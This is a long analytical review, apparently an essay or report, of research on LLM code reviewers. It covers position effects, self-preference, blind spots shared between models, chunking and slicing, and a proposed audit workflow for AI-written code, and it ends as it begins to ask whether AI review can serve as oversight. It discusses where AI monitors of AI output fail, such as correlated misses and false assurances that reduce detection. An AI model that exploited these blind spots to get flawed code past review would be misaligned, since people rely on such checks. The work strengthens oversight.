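The main results of *Sphinx*, SWR-Bench, MCR-Bench and CR-Bench give scores by language, type of flaw, severity or review round, but do not break recall down by position in the file. *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for working at the level of files or commits and missing line-level detail. Some less prominent benchmark may report recall by position, but it is not a standard measure.

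MCR-Bench could provide a first estimate of how a flaw's position affects detection with little work, because its data are public and its ground truth includes the file and line of each flaw. It contains about 5,400 flaws, an average of 2.4 per request. Researchers could compare early and late flaws within the same request, which would keep the input length the same for both. This would avoid the main problem in Sovrano and colleagues' analysis of real files, which could not separate position from size. Different kinds of flaw may still be more common near the top or bottom of a file. The analysis should also use only flaws that are new in each round, because the earlier discussion would otherwise reveal some of the answers.

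A benchmark for long AI-written files would have to be built differently. It should start with complete programs of perhaps 500 to 4,000 lines, written by several models, and use mistakes that those models actually made. These mistakes will not be spread evenly through the files, but in many languages a script can move most functions without changing what the program does. The script could make five versions of each file by cutting the list of functions at five evenly spaced points and moving everything before the cut to the end. Each flaw would then appear about once in every fifth of the file. Nearly every function would keep the same neighbours, and the program's tests could confirm that its behaviour had not changed.

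Each file should have one version with several flaws, others with fewer, and a fully corrected one as the control. *RTLReviewBench* likewise recommends using real defects where possible and matched items to measure both missed flaws and false rejections.

New AI-written files have no history of bug fixes, so the initial list of flaws will be incomplete. People should check a sample of the reports that match no listed flaw, add any real flaws to the list and rescore every reviewer. Otherwise, a reviewer that found unlisted flaws late in the file would seem to raise more false alarms there.

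Repeated runs are necessary because a reviewer may find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. Three runs on 100 files, each in five orders and in both a flawed and a corrected version, would require 3,000 reviews per model. David and Gervais paid about $3.40 per attempt for GPT-5.5, so testing a similar agent would cost about $10,000. A model that read each file once without tools would cost much less, and human checking could easily be the largest expense.

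## Whether AI-written code is harder for an AI to review

AI-written code may contain different flaws from human-written code. An LLM reviewer may find a smaller share of the flaws in AI-written code, and it may favour code that its own model wrote. Any of these three claims could be true without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, a reviewer that doesn't favour its own model's code could still miss a flaw in it, because the misconception that caused the flaw also makes it look correct.

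### Different flaws

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human-written code. It also had more unused constructs, hardcoded debugging and high-risk vulnerabilities. The human-written code had more problems that make a program hard to maintain.

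By contrast, *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports fewer bugs overall in model-written solutions, although on competition-level problems they sometimes had structural issues that the human solutions lacked. It counted bugs with SonarQube, which checks code against fixed rules and can easily miss a tidy function that returns the wrong result. The two results are compatible, since AI-written code could have fewer flaws but more serious ones.

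AI-written code has only partly different kinds of flaws from human-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one earlier analysis in which code from OpenAI's early Codex model shared common mistakes with human code, and another that lists ten bug patterns different from human ones. On security, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of AI-written code typically have no matched human-written baseline. Without one, a difference in flaws may only reflect what people ask models to write.

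A different mix of flaws in AI-written code would change a reviewer's recall even if authorship itself had no effect. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, most models did far worse on performance flaws than on security flaws. Suppose a reviewer has a recall of zero on performance flaws and 0.7 on every other kind. If performance flaws rise from 10% to 20% of the total, its overall recall falls from 0.63 to 0.56, although no flaw has become harder to find.

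In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that flaws in AI-written code are harder for people to see than flaws in human-written code. Human programmers make slips and misjudgements that a reviewer can often catch by thinking differently, whereas a model produces likely-looking text, so even its faulty code looks plausible. The argument concerns human reviewers, and Spinellis does not measure the effect. The problem could be worse for an LLM reviewer, which learned what plausible code looks like in much the same way as the model that wrote the code.

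### OpenAI's comparison of recall

Trębacz and colleagues made a direct comparison in December 2025. They started with issues that an earlier review model had raised in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed. They measured how many of those issues GPT-5.1-Codex also found at different inference budgets (the amount of computation it could spend on a review).

Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex-written code. It also fell faster on the Codex-written code as the budget shrank, although the reviewer still found a substantial share of the issues at low budgets. A team that uses quick reviews to save money may therefore see a larger drop in recall on AI-written code.

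In ordinary use, 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led authors to change their code, compared with 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" and that oversight is not meaningfully weakened.

That conclusion is reasonable as a claim about the usefulness of the comments. The gap of seven percentage points is modest, and part of it may come from people who delegated a change to Codex and then discarded it to start again, which would look the same as ignoring a correct comment. But "similarly effective" is too strong as a claim about missed flaws, because these rates leave out flaws the reviewer never commented on, and the team's only recall data show a disadvantage on AI-written code.

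It is also unclear how much of the recall gap comes from authorship. Trębacz and colleagues do not report matching the two sets of issues by type, severity or size of change. If the Codex-written changes were longer, for example, their length could explain part of the gap. The same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex, so the comparison can't show whether other models would have the same difficulty.

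### Why known issues can't reveal what was missed

The test set adds a further problem, because an issue could enter it only if someone had already found it. In this invented example, the human-written and AI-written code each contain 100 real flaws, but the earlier reviewer found fewer of those in the AI-written code:

| | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 100 | 100 |
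| Found earlier, so in the test set | 60 | 40 |
| Found again by the new reviewer | 54 | 36 |
| Recall on the test set | 90% | 90% |
| True recall, if the new reviewer finds nothing else | 54% | 36% |

The new reviewer misses far more flaws in the AI-written code, but the test shows no difference between the two kinds of code because it leaves out the flaws that nobody found earlier. There are 40 of these in the human-written code and 60 in the AI-written code.

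The true gap in OpenAI's data could also be smaller than the measured one if the new reviewer found many unlisted flaws in Codex-written code. But an earlier generation of a similar review model helped choose the test issues, so the results would not show any weakness that the two generations share.

### Preference for a model's own code

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4 turbo and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, for self-preference. Each model judged whether Java and Python functions did what their descriptions asked. Human programmers and the same eight models had written the functions, and software tests determined which were correct.

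The researchers measured a judge's bias as the share of functions it accepted minus the share that passed the tests. A judge that accepts 70% of a set in which 40% pass has a bias of +0.30. On Java, GPT-4 turbo's bias was +0.41 for its own functions and between +0.19 and +0.35 for the other models' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers classed the effect as negligible. No other judge significantly favoured its own code.

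All eight judges had a negative bias on human-written code, at −0.47 for GPT-4 turbo. Crupi and colleagues conclude that LLMs underestimate human code, perhaps because it looks less natural to them. But the measure exaggerates the contrast with model-written code, because the study kept only human functions that passed the tests, so the bias on them could never be above zero. A judge that accepted a random 60% of all functions would score −0.40 on the human code and +0.20 on model-written code with a 40% pass rate.

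A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. A bias of −0.47 means that GPT-4 turbo accepted 53% of the human-written ones. Its other published Java scores imply that it accepted about 80% of the correct model-written ones, so a sizeable gap remains. But the human-written functions covered every problem, while the correct model-written ones covered only problems that at least one model could solve, so GPT-4 turbo may have rejected more human code because the problems were harder. The human set also contained no incorrect functions, so the results can't be used to compare how many flaws the judges missed in each kind of code.

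The human-written code is therefore weak evidence of a preference for AI code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) is more informative about whether a model prefers its own code, because its test separates authorship from style. Judges compared two solutions to the same short Python problem, without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one.

In 75.2% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose Claude's solution in 63.4% of the same pairs, so Claude favored its own work by 11.8 percentage points more than Gemini did.

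Much of this seems to be a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, a written description inside the function, Claude chose it 84% of the time. Claude also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it judged pairs by Gemini and DeepSeek. It showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, which also had documentation.

Barkhordar and Thapa then normalized the code with a program that removed docstrings, comments and type annotations, gave local variables neutral names and standardized the formatting. These changes did not affect the test results. Claude now chose its own solution 1.1 points less often than Gemini did, so the preference had disappeared, though only 184 pairs still differed after normalization, too few to rule out a small remaining preference. The solutions also averaged only 7 to 20 lines before normalization, and apart from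 GPT-5 the judges in this test were smaller, faster or older models.

The models could barely recognize their own code either. When asked whether they had written a given solution, their balanced accuracy was 49% to 58%, where 50% is chance. A reviewer that can't recognize its own work is unlikely to favour it deliberately, but a label could identify the author. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve cues, including a note that a candidate came from the judge's own model family. Several systematically changed verdicts on identical code. With a GPT-based judge, the largest drop in accuracy, from 77% to 63%, came from a cue that drew attention to irrelevant qualities. Leaving out the author's name and any praise of the code is an easy precaution.

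In all three studies, the models gave verdicts or made choices rather than listing flaws. A model might prefer well-documented code and still report every flaw in it, so self-preference does not by itself imply lower recall.

### Shared blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of flaw that a reviewer consistently misses. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a library function returns the time in UTC, when it returns local time. If the model writes a scheduling program based on that mistake, a second copy of the model may review the faulty line and mark it correct. Starting a new conversation does not help, because the mistake is in what the model learned. A different model might have learned how the function works and flag the line.

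*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) treats AI review of AI-written code as a problem of correlated errors. Models from the same family share architecture and training data, so they may fail on the same code. For code review, this is still a hypothesis and has not been measured.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two reviewers each have a recall of 0.6, so each misses 40. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it will miss 40% of the 40 flaws the first missed, and 16 will get through. If it misses exactly the same flaws as the first, all 40 will get through. Each reviewer's recall is 0.6 in both cases, so you can't tell from their individual scores which case applies.

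Two models' misses will be correlated if both are worse at finding flaws in the same part of a file, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose the flaws are evenly spread and both models have a recall of 0.8 in the first half of the file and 0.4 in the second. If their misses are independent within each half, 4% of the early flaws (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% of the late ones (0.6 × 0.6) will get past both. That is 20% overall, compared with 16% if their misses were independent across the whole file, and nine tenths of the missed flaws are in the second half.

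### How far the misses overlap

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compares how many errors two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found in documents written by Opus. Opus wrote 30 documents, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. In the first run, a new session of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two found 35 of the same errors and together missed 65, or 43%.

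If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 36% of the flaws. The joint miss rate could not have exceeded 57%, the share GPT-5.4 missed on its own. The actual rate was about a third of the way from 36% to 57%. With the same degree of overlap, two reviewers that each find 60% of flaws would both miss about 24%.

Overlap also makes it hard to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and researchers could treat two reviews the same way. Assuming the findings are independent, the estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but the actual total was 150. The estimate is about a third too low because the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This overlap does not have to come from shared training, since some errors may be hard for any reader to find.

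Repeated reviews by one model overlapped more than reviews by different models. When Opus reviewed twice, both reviews found an average of 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The average overlap was 59% for two GPT-5.4 reviews, 46% between Opus and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Opus and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in recall could explain part of this gap, because a reviewer that finds few errors can't overlap much with one that finds many.

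One review each by Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on a slightly smaller set, and the mixed pair's advantage over them was not statistically significant. Much of the gain over Opus may therefore come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. The scoring may also have put Opus at a disadvantage, because it relied partly on matching Korean keywords and many of Opus's reviews were in English.

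On the ten code files, Opus found 37% of the errors in its own work and GPT-5.4, which also had the original request, found 40%. This small difference is little evidence that Opus is especially bad at finding errors in its own code. However, Opus had planted those errors on purpose, and a model may recognize a deliberate error more easily than one caused by its own misconception.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used mistakes that a model had made naturally. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones. Reviewers from the same company and from another company each read these functions eight times, along with 150 correct ones. A function counted as flagged if any of the eight readings objected to it:

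| Reviewer | What counts as an objection | Flawed functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | only findings serious enough to block the code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | only findings serious enough to block the code | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the stricter rule, Sonnet, which comes from the same company as Haiku, seems to miss nearly all of Haiku's mistakes. Under the looser rule, it flags more of them than the competing model does, but it also flags more correct code. Sonnet evidently noticed something in many flawed functions but rated it as minor. Its settings also made its answers nearly identical from one reading to the next, so it gained less from repeated readings. After a single reading, the gap between the two models under the stricter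 rule was 10 points instead of 26. The comparison doesn't show that models from one company share blind spots, and Dong doesn't claim that it does.

Across six models and forty readings, no review found the flaw in 32 of the 110 flawed functions (29%). Two models later examined these cases and judged that in 25 of them the written specification did not make clear what the function should do. If they were right, reviewers missed most of these flaws because they lacked information, and a reviewer from another company would have had the same problem. No person checked these judgements, so it is uncertain how many of the misses came from missing information and how many from blind spots the models share.

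Kumar and colleagues also report a shared blind spot of 19 diffs, out of 150, in which none of their five models found anything. When they combined Claude Haiku 4.5's findings with a second model's, F1 fell because the second model added false alarms and few new correct findings. Their list of flaws in real diffs was unreliable, so some of the 19 may contain no flaw that a reviewer could have found.

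A difference between two models' findings can also come from chance. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), an OpenAI Codex reviewer and Claude Opus each found problems in the same code that the other missed. Neither model reviewed the code twice under the same conditions, so it is unknown how many of those differences would have appeared between two runs of one model.

Most data on correlated errors comes from outside code review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was about 2 points higher for models from the same company, after accounting for accuracy. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different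 companies.

The 60% figure can't replace the overlap in the worked example, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Code review depends on how often the second reviewer misses a flaw that the first missed. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that two strong models from different companies will fail independently. If it holds for code review, better models will miss fewer flaws, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the flaws that the first one misses.

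## How to design a review so that late flaws are found

A second model catches only some of the flaws the first one missed. A team can also change how much code the reviewer sees at once, the order it sees the code in, and the tools it can use. Researchers have tested some of these changes, though rarely on files of thousands of lines.

### Cutting the file into pieces

Chunking means cutting a file into pieces and having the model review each one separately. This keeps flaws from appearing late in the text the model reads, since no line in a 500-character piece is more than about 12 lines from the top. After their controlled position test, Sovrano and colleagues tried chunking on the 794 real vulnerable files. A program cut each file into pieces made of whole lines, with a limit of 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, and the same six models answered the same prompt for every piece.

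| Vulnerability | Piece size with the highest recall (characters) | GPT-4 turbo's recall, whole file | GPT-4 turbo's recall, best pieces | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6,500 for two models, 1,500 for two, 3,000 for one, 500 for one | .600 | .657 | 9.5% |
| SQL injection | 500 for three models, 1,500 for three | .466 | .630 | 35% |
| Cross-site scripting | 500 for five models, 1,500 for one | .243 | .404 | 66% |

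Recall rose by a relative 37% on average across the models and vulnerability types. In absolute terms, the average gain over all 18 combinations of model and type was about 12 percentage points. GPT-4 turbo's recall on cross-site scripting rose by 66%, or 16 percentage points, but it still missed six in ten of those flaws.

Even this figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of four sizes for each combination using the same files on which they reported its score. They also give the gain for all flaws together, so we can't tell whether detection improved most for late flaws.

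Chunking also lets the model give more answers. The prompt allows one line per input, so a 10,000-character file gets one answer when whole and about 20 when split into 500-character pieces. This would greatly help a reviewer that has no trouble reading late code but stops at the first suspicious line. The experiment therefore supports chunking as a remedy but doesn't show why it works.

The drawback of chunking is false alarms. Suppose a 25,000-character file has one flaw and a program cuts it into 50 pieces, so that 49 are clean. If each clean piece has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92%, and the expected number is about 2.5. With a recall of .404, the reviewer would make about six false reports for every correct one.

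The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is low for these models. GPT-4 turbo's accuracy on cross-site scripting was .492 with 500-character pieces. Most of those pieces were clean, so it must have flagged roughly half of the clean ones. At that rate, the example would produce about 25 false alarms. The prompt probably contributed, because its only worked example ends in YES. Adding instructions doesn't necessarily help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticize correct code more.

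### What a piece leaves out

Sovrano and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to lost context. Suppose line 40 of a file rejects any user name with characters other than letters and digits, and line 300 inserts the name into a database command. A model given only lines 290 to 310 would report SQL injection, because the user's text seems to go straight into the command. That report would be reasonable given those lines, but wrong because the check on line 40 blocks the attack. All six models made this kind of mistake.

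The same gap can hide a real flaw. If the check at line 40 lets quotation marks through, a model reviewing only line 300 may still pass it, on the assumption that earlier code has cleaned the name. Line 40 also passes when reviewed alone, because nothing there shows that the name will end up in a database command.

Reviewers that receive a whole change have a milder form of the problem. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about how code functions from the best tool in their benchmark, and attributed 48% to missing context. In one, the tool warned that a value might have the wrong type, although code in the same commit explicitly created it with the right type.

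The program in the experiment could cut a function in half, so a simple improvement is to cut only between functions. Another is to overlap the pieces. If each 150-line piece repeats the last 30 lines of the previous one, any stretch of up to 30 lines appears whole in at least one piece, but the model has to read about 25% more text. Both ideas are reasonable, but apparently neither has been tested as a remedy for late flaws. With either one, lines far apart, such as 40 and 300, would still be in different pieces.

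Program slicing starts from a line of code and uses the program's structure to collect the statements that affect it, wherever they are. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested slicing on C++ code from a short-video service. They traced failures that had cost the company money back to the changes that introduced them. The percentages they report imply 45 such cases, each with one key bug.

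A quantized (compressed) version of Llama 3.1 405B found 24% of the key bugs when given only the diff and 32% when given the smallest function around the change. It found 37% with Left Flow slices, which follow the variables that the code assigns, and 39% with Full Flow slices, which also follow the values it reads and list the functions it calls. Averaged over three runs, Left Flow found six more bugs than the diff and Full Flow found seven more. These two results are too close to support the suggestion by Lu and colleagues, who prefer Left Flow, that the longer slices distract the model. With each kind of slice, the model also found some bugs that it missed with the others.

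Since slicing alone still produced far too many comments, they added several roles, all played by the same model:

1. Three reviewers read each slice and score their own comments from 1 to 7 on whether the point is trivial, whether the problem is real and how severe it is. Software discards comments with a low score on either of the first two questions and keeps each reviewer's five most severe.
2. A meta-reviewer merges the three lists and drops anything that only one reviewer raised.
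3. A validator returns to the code, scores the remaining comments again and removes the weak ones.

With Left Flow slices, the stages had these results:

| Stage | Key bugs found | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| One reviewer, ten most severe comments | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| One reviewer, five most severe | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| One reviewer, three most severe | 17.8% | 90.0% |
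| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The validator cut the false-alarm rate by 12 percentage points but also discarded 5 of the 14 key bugs that had reached it. The effect varied widely between models. It kept all 12 key bugs with Mistral Large but only one of nine with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The false-alarm rate also seems to improve when the system makes no comments. One version of the system found no key bugs and still had a rate of 46.7% (21 of 45), so changes with no comments probably counted as having no false alarms. Among changes where the system found the key bug, the rate fell from 68% to 44% with the validator, so the validator does seem to remove bad comments as well as good ones.

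### Letting the reviewer open files and run code

An agent with access to the repository can look up the missing check itself. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without repository access and code execution, and had people rate its comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. With both, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Its precision and its recall for critical issues therefore both rose, although recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws the commits contained.

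The test added both abilities together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Running the code might be especially useful for late flaws, because when a test crashes the program, the error gives the line where it failed, whether that is line 100 or line 2,900. This is an inference, because the OpenAI results aren't broken down by position.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a similar experience with its reviewer, Bugbot. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, reports that the largest gains came from replacing a fixed sequence of passes with an agent that chose where to look. Over 11 versions, the share of reported bugs that the code's authors fixed rose from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of reports per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Kaplan doesn't say how much of this came from the agent, and the figures leave out bugs that Bugbot missed.

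The agent was also too cautious at first. Cursor had told its earlier reviewer to hold back, but had to tell the agent to investigate every suspicious pattern and to report when in doubt. A prompt that suits one design may therefore lead another to report too few flaws.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the value of a comment also gives a minimum level of confidence. Let P be the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost saved if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

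P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0, which means P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a warning takes 15 minutes and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage. The threshold is then 0.5 / 1.25, or 40%, for a small bug that would take an hour to deal with later, and 0.5 / 50.25, or about 1%, for a vulnerability that would take 50 hours. A reviewer with a fixed threshold of 40% would be about right for the small bug but would suppress almost every uncertain warning about the vulnerability.

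OpenAI gave up some recall because developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms. This concern is realistic. One experienced reviewer interviewed for *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* said that "even one false positive can erode trust." But an audit has different priorities because it is meant to find as many flaws as possible before release. Its readers expect to check suspicions, and a missed flaw may be much worse than an afternoon of checking.

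In Lu's results, cutting one reviewer's list from the ten most severe comments to the top three lost nearly half of the key bugs and lowered the false-alarm rate by only about one point. The model's severity scores were evidently poor at separating the key bugs from the other comments. Readers of an audit are better served by the full list in order of severity, so that they can decide where to stop.

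A fixed confidence threshold might also make a position effect worse. If a model is 60% sure of a flaw near the start of a file and 35% sure of the same flaw near the end, a 40% threshold removes only the late finding. Testing this hypothesis would require the model's confidence at each position.

### Reading the file more than once

Single runs were unstable, so Zeng and colleagues tested running the same review several times and having a model merge the reports. Across five runs of one model, only 27 correct findings appeared in every run.

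Merging ten runs raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 13.9% to 30.4% and its F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. Precision, calculated from these figures, stayed at about 17%, so correct findings and false alarms both roughly doubled. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Five merged runs of Flash had a slightly higher F1 than one run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (20.5% against 19.4%) and cost about a third less.

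Repeated runs may help partly because one run reports so few flaws. Zeng and colleagues broke down Gemini 2.5 Pro's results by the number of known flaws in a pull request. Recall was 38% with one flaw, 24% with two, 16% with three and 9% with five or more. The model therefore found an average of 0.4 to 0.5 flaws per request in requests with one to four flaws. Count bias would produce this pattern, but requests with many flaws may also be longer and harder.

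*Adversarial Review* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It had a model write programs, receive a review and revise its code once. The programs passed their tests 77% of the time with one reviewer and 75% with two independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured the revised code, not the flaws found, so the second reviewer could have found more real flaws with little effect on the pass rate. The result does suggest that additional reports help little if the model that receives them can't use them well.

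None of these tests changed the order of the code between runs. Suppose recall is 0.8 for flaws in the first half of the input and 0.4 for those in the second, and misses in separate passes are independent:

| Passes | Flaws in the first half of the file | Flaws in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the original order | 80% | 40% |
| Two, both in the original order | 96% | 64% |
| Two, one with the functions reversed | 88% | 88% |

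A second pass with the functions in reverse order puts every late flaw near the top in one of the two passes. If the passes miss flaws independently, this evens out recall across the file and raises the average from 80% to 88%. Real passes tend to miss the same flaws, as two different models do, so the gains would be smaller. The code inside each function has to stay unchanged, and each line should keep its original number so that reports still point to the right place.

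Early versions of Bugbot used a form of this method, running eight passes with the diff in a different random order each time and discarding any bug that only one pass had found. Kaplan calls combining parallel passes one of the most effective early improvements, but engineers at Cursor judged it by impression, and he gives no figure for the effect of order. No controlled result for shuffling seems to be available.

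Voting, which keeps only the flaws that more than one pass reports, is a poor choice for an audit. If each pass has a 10% chance of finding a hard flaw, at least one of eight independent passes will find it 57% of the time, but at least two will find it only 19% of the time. Agreement between passes is more useful for deciding which reported flaws to check first.

A separate pass for each type of flaw might also help, but this is untested. Sovrano and colleagues always named one type in the prompt, so they did not compare this approach with a general request. Separate passes should reduce count bias, because each has fewer flaws to list. They would also produce more false alarms, because naming a type encourages the model to report an example of it. It therefore seems sensible to reserve them for code where one type is especially likely or dangerous, such as functions that build database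 commands.

A record of which parts of the code the reviewer examined would reveal late sections that an agent never opened. Software can build this record from the agent's log of opened files and line ranges, which is better than relying on the model's own account. Even an accurate log only shows that a line was in the input, not that the model analysed it. No published test seems to show that keeping this record increases recall.

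People could use the record to decide where to read. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes that reviewers divide their effort according to the risk of each code segment. The proposal comes from design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, but the company's account does not report whether people find more flaws this way.

### Notes from static analysis

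Static analysis software examines code without running it, and teams often give its output to an LLM reviewer. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that some of this output can lower recall. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched, and added notes from an analyser they had built. Some notes were true, some claimed that a missing check was present (false assurances), and some claimed that an existing check was missing (false alarms). One false assurance said that line 12 checked a number before use, but line 12 only returned −1.

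A DeepSeek chat model detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes about their operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The detection rate fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are current models in 2026. In a replication with seven models, the drop was statistically significant for four.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. With them, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on patched functions rose from 67% to 79%. A warning that a check was missing seems to have made the model look for the check, which it then found, whereas an assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. When Liu and Gao asked the model directly to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could have recognized most of these errors.

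Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. It worked better to check the notes in a separate call and then show the reviewer which claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

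True notes helped by only about two points, so a team risks more than it gains by passing an analyser's guarantees straight to the reviewer. The study tested Chinese models on single functions, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in long files and other companies' models is unknown. The problem could be worse in a long file, where the supposed check may be hundreds of lines away.

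This also affects how to restore context to a piece of code. A note such as "the user name has been validated" is an assurance that may be wrong. Including the validating function's code takes more space but lets the model check the validation directly.

Checklists also need care. In a pilot with 30 pairs, the DeepSeek model judged 11 pairs correctly when it received the analyser's facts as notes, but only five or six when it received them as a checklist. It declared more functions safe after working through the checklist. Asking a reviewer to tick off every function to prove it covered them all could have the same effect.

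### A workflow for a 3,000-line file

At 40 characters a line, a 3,000-line file has about 120,000 characters, or 30,000 tokens. The following workflow combines the methods above to audit a file of that size. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the piece size is based on models from 2023 and 2024, so both are starting points.

1. **Run the ordinary checks.** Compile the program, run its tests and run a static analyser. Keep the analyser's alarms as leads for the reviewer and withhold its assurances.
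2. **Review the whole file twice with an agent.** Give it the specification, the repository and permission to run code. Ask for every flaw with its line number and set no limit on the number of reports. Use the original order for the first pass and reverse the functions for the second. Tool access has evidence behind it, while the reversal is only reasoned.
3. **Review the file in pieces.** Cut it between functions into about 20 pieces of roughly 150 lines, close to the largest size that Sovrano and colleagues tested. Add the code of the checks, definitions and called functions that each piece depends on. Chunking and slicing have each raised recall in tests, but not in this combination.
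4. **Add passes for specific flaws.** Where the code handles passwords, payments, file paths or database commands, ask about one relevant type at a time. This step is only reasoned.
5. **Merge the reports without voting.** Group those that describe the same flaw and keep the ones that only one pass found. Put the most severe first, with agreement between passes as a second criterion.
6. **Check each report in a separate call.** Ask the model to write a test that fails because of the flaw, or to quote the code that proves the report wrong. Keep the rejected reports in a second list and have a person read a sample, because Lu's validator discarded real bugs.
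7. **Compare the record with the file.** Use the agent's log to list any functions it never opened, and send those back for review. This step is also only reasoned.
8. **Fix the confirmed flaws and repeat steps 2 to 6.** With fewer flaws in the file, count bias should hide fewer of those that remain. Stop when a full round confirms nothing new.

To check whether this process still misses late flaws, the team can seed flaws in throwaway copies of the file. It divides the file into five 600-line regions and chooses two sets of five flaws, preferably mistakes the model that wrote the file is known to make. A failing test should confirm that each flaw breaks the program.

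The first copy gets one flaw from the first set in each region. In each of the next four copies, every flaw moves along by one region, so that it appears once in each of the five regions. Another five copies are made the same way with the second set. Across all ten copies, each region has ten seeded flaws of the same overall difficulty, while no copy has more than five. The reviewer must not see the version history, which would reveal the changes.

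The copies have to go through the same review as the real file. If an agent's review costs $15 to $25, as Anthropic quotes for its own product, reviewing ten copies twice each costs $300 to $500. That is too much to spend on every file, but a team could run this test once for each new model or prompt and pool the results from several files.

An invented result shows how to use the measurements. The last column divides the number of confirmed real flaws by the seeded recall, which estimates the total, and then subtracts the confirmed ones:

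| Lines | Seeded flaws found, of 10 | Real flaws confirmed in the first round | Estimated real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 601–1,200 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 1,201–1,800 | 7 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1,801–2,400 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2,401–3,000 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |

The reviewer found 17 of the 20 seeded flaws in the first two regions and 10 of the 20 in the last two. If region made no difference and the placements were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Single regions contain too few flaws to compare, since finding 7 out of 10 in one and 5 out of 10 in another could easily reflect the same recall.

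After the first round, an estimated eight real flaws remained in the file, five of them in the last 1,200 lines. Seeded flaws are often easier to find than real ones, so the true number is probably higher. A person with time to read 40% of the file should start at line 1,801, unless code elsewhere would do much more damage if it failed.

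## Whether AI review can serve as oversight of AI-written code

Oversight here means a check that lets people justifiably rely on code they have not read. Most programmers already rely on a compiler they have never read, but it has a long record and many users who would notice if it failed. A 2,000-line file that a model has just written has no such record, so an AI review would have to supply much of the justification for relying on it.

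The argument that it can do so has five premises:

1. People cannot read all the code that models now write.
2. Finding a flaw is easier than writing correct code.
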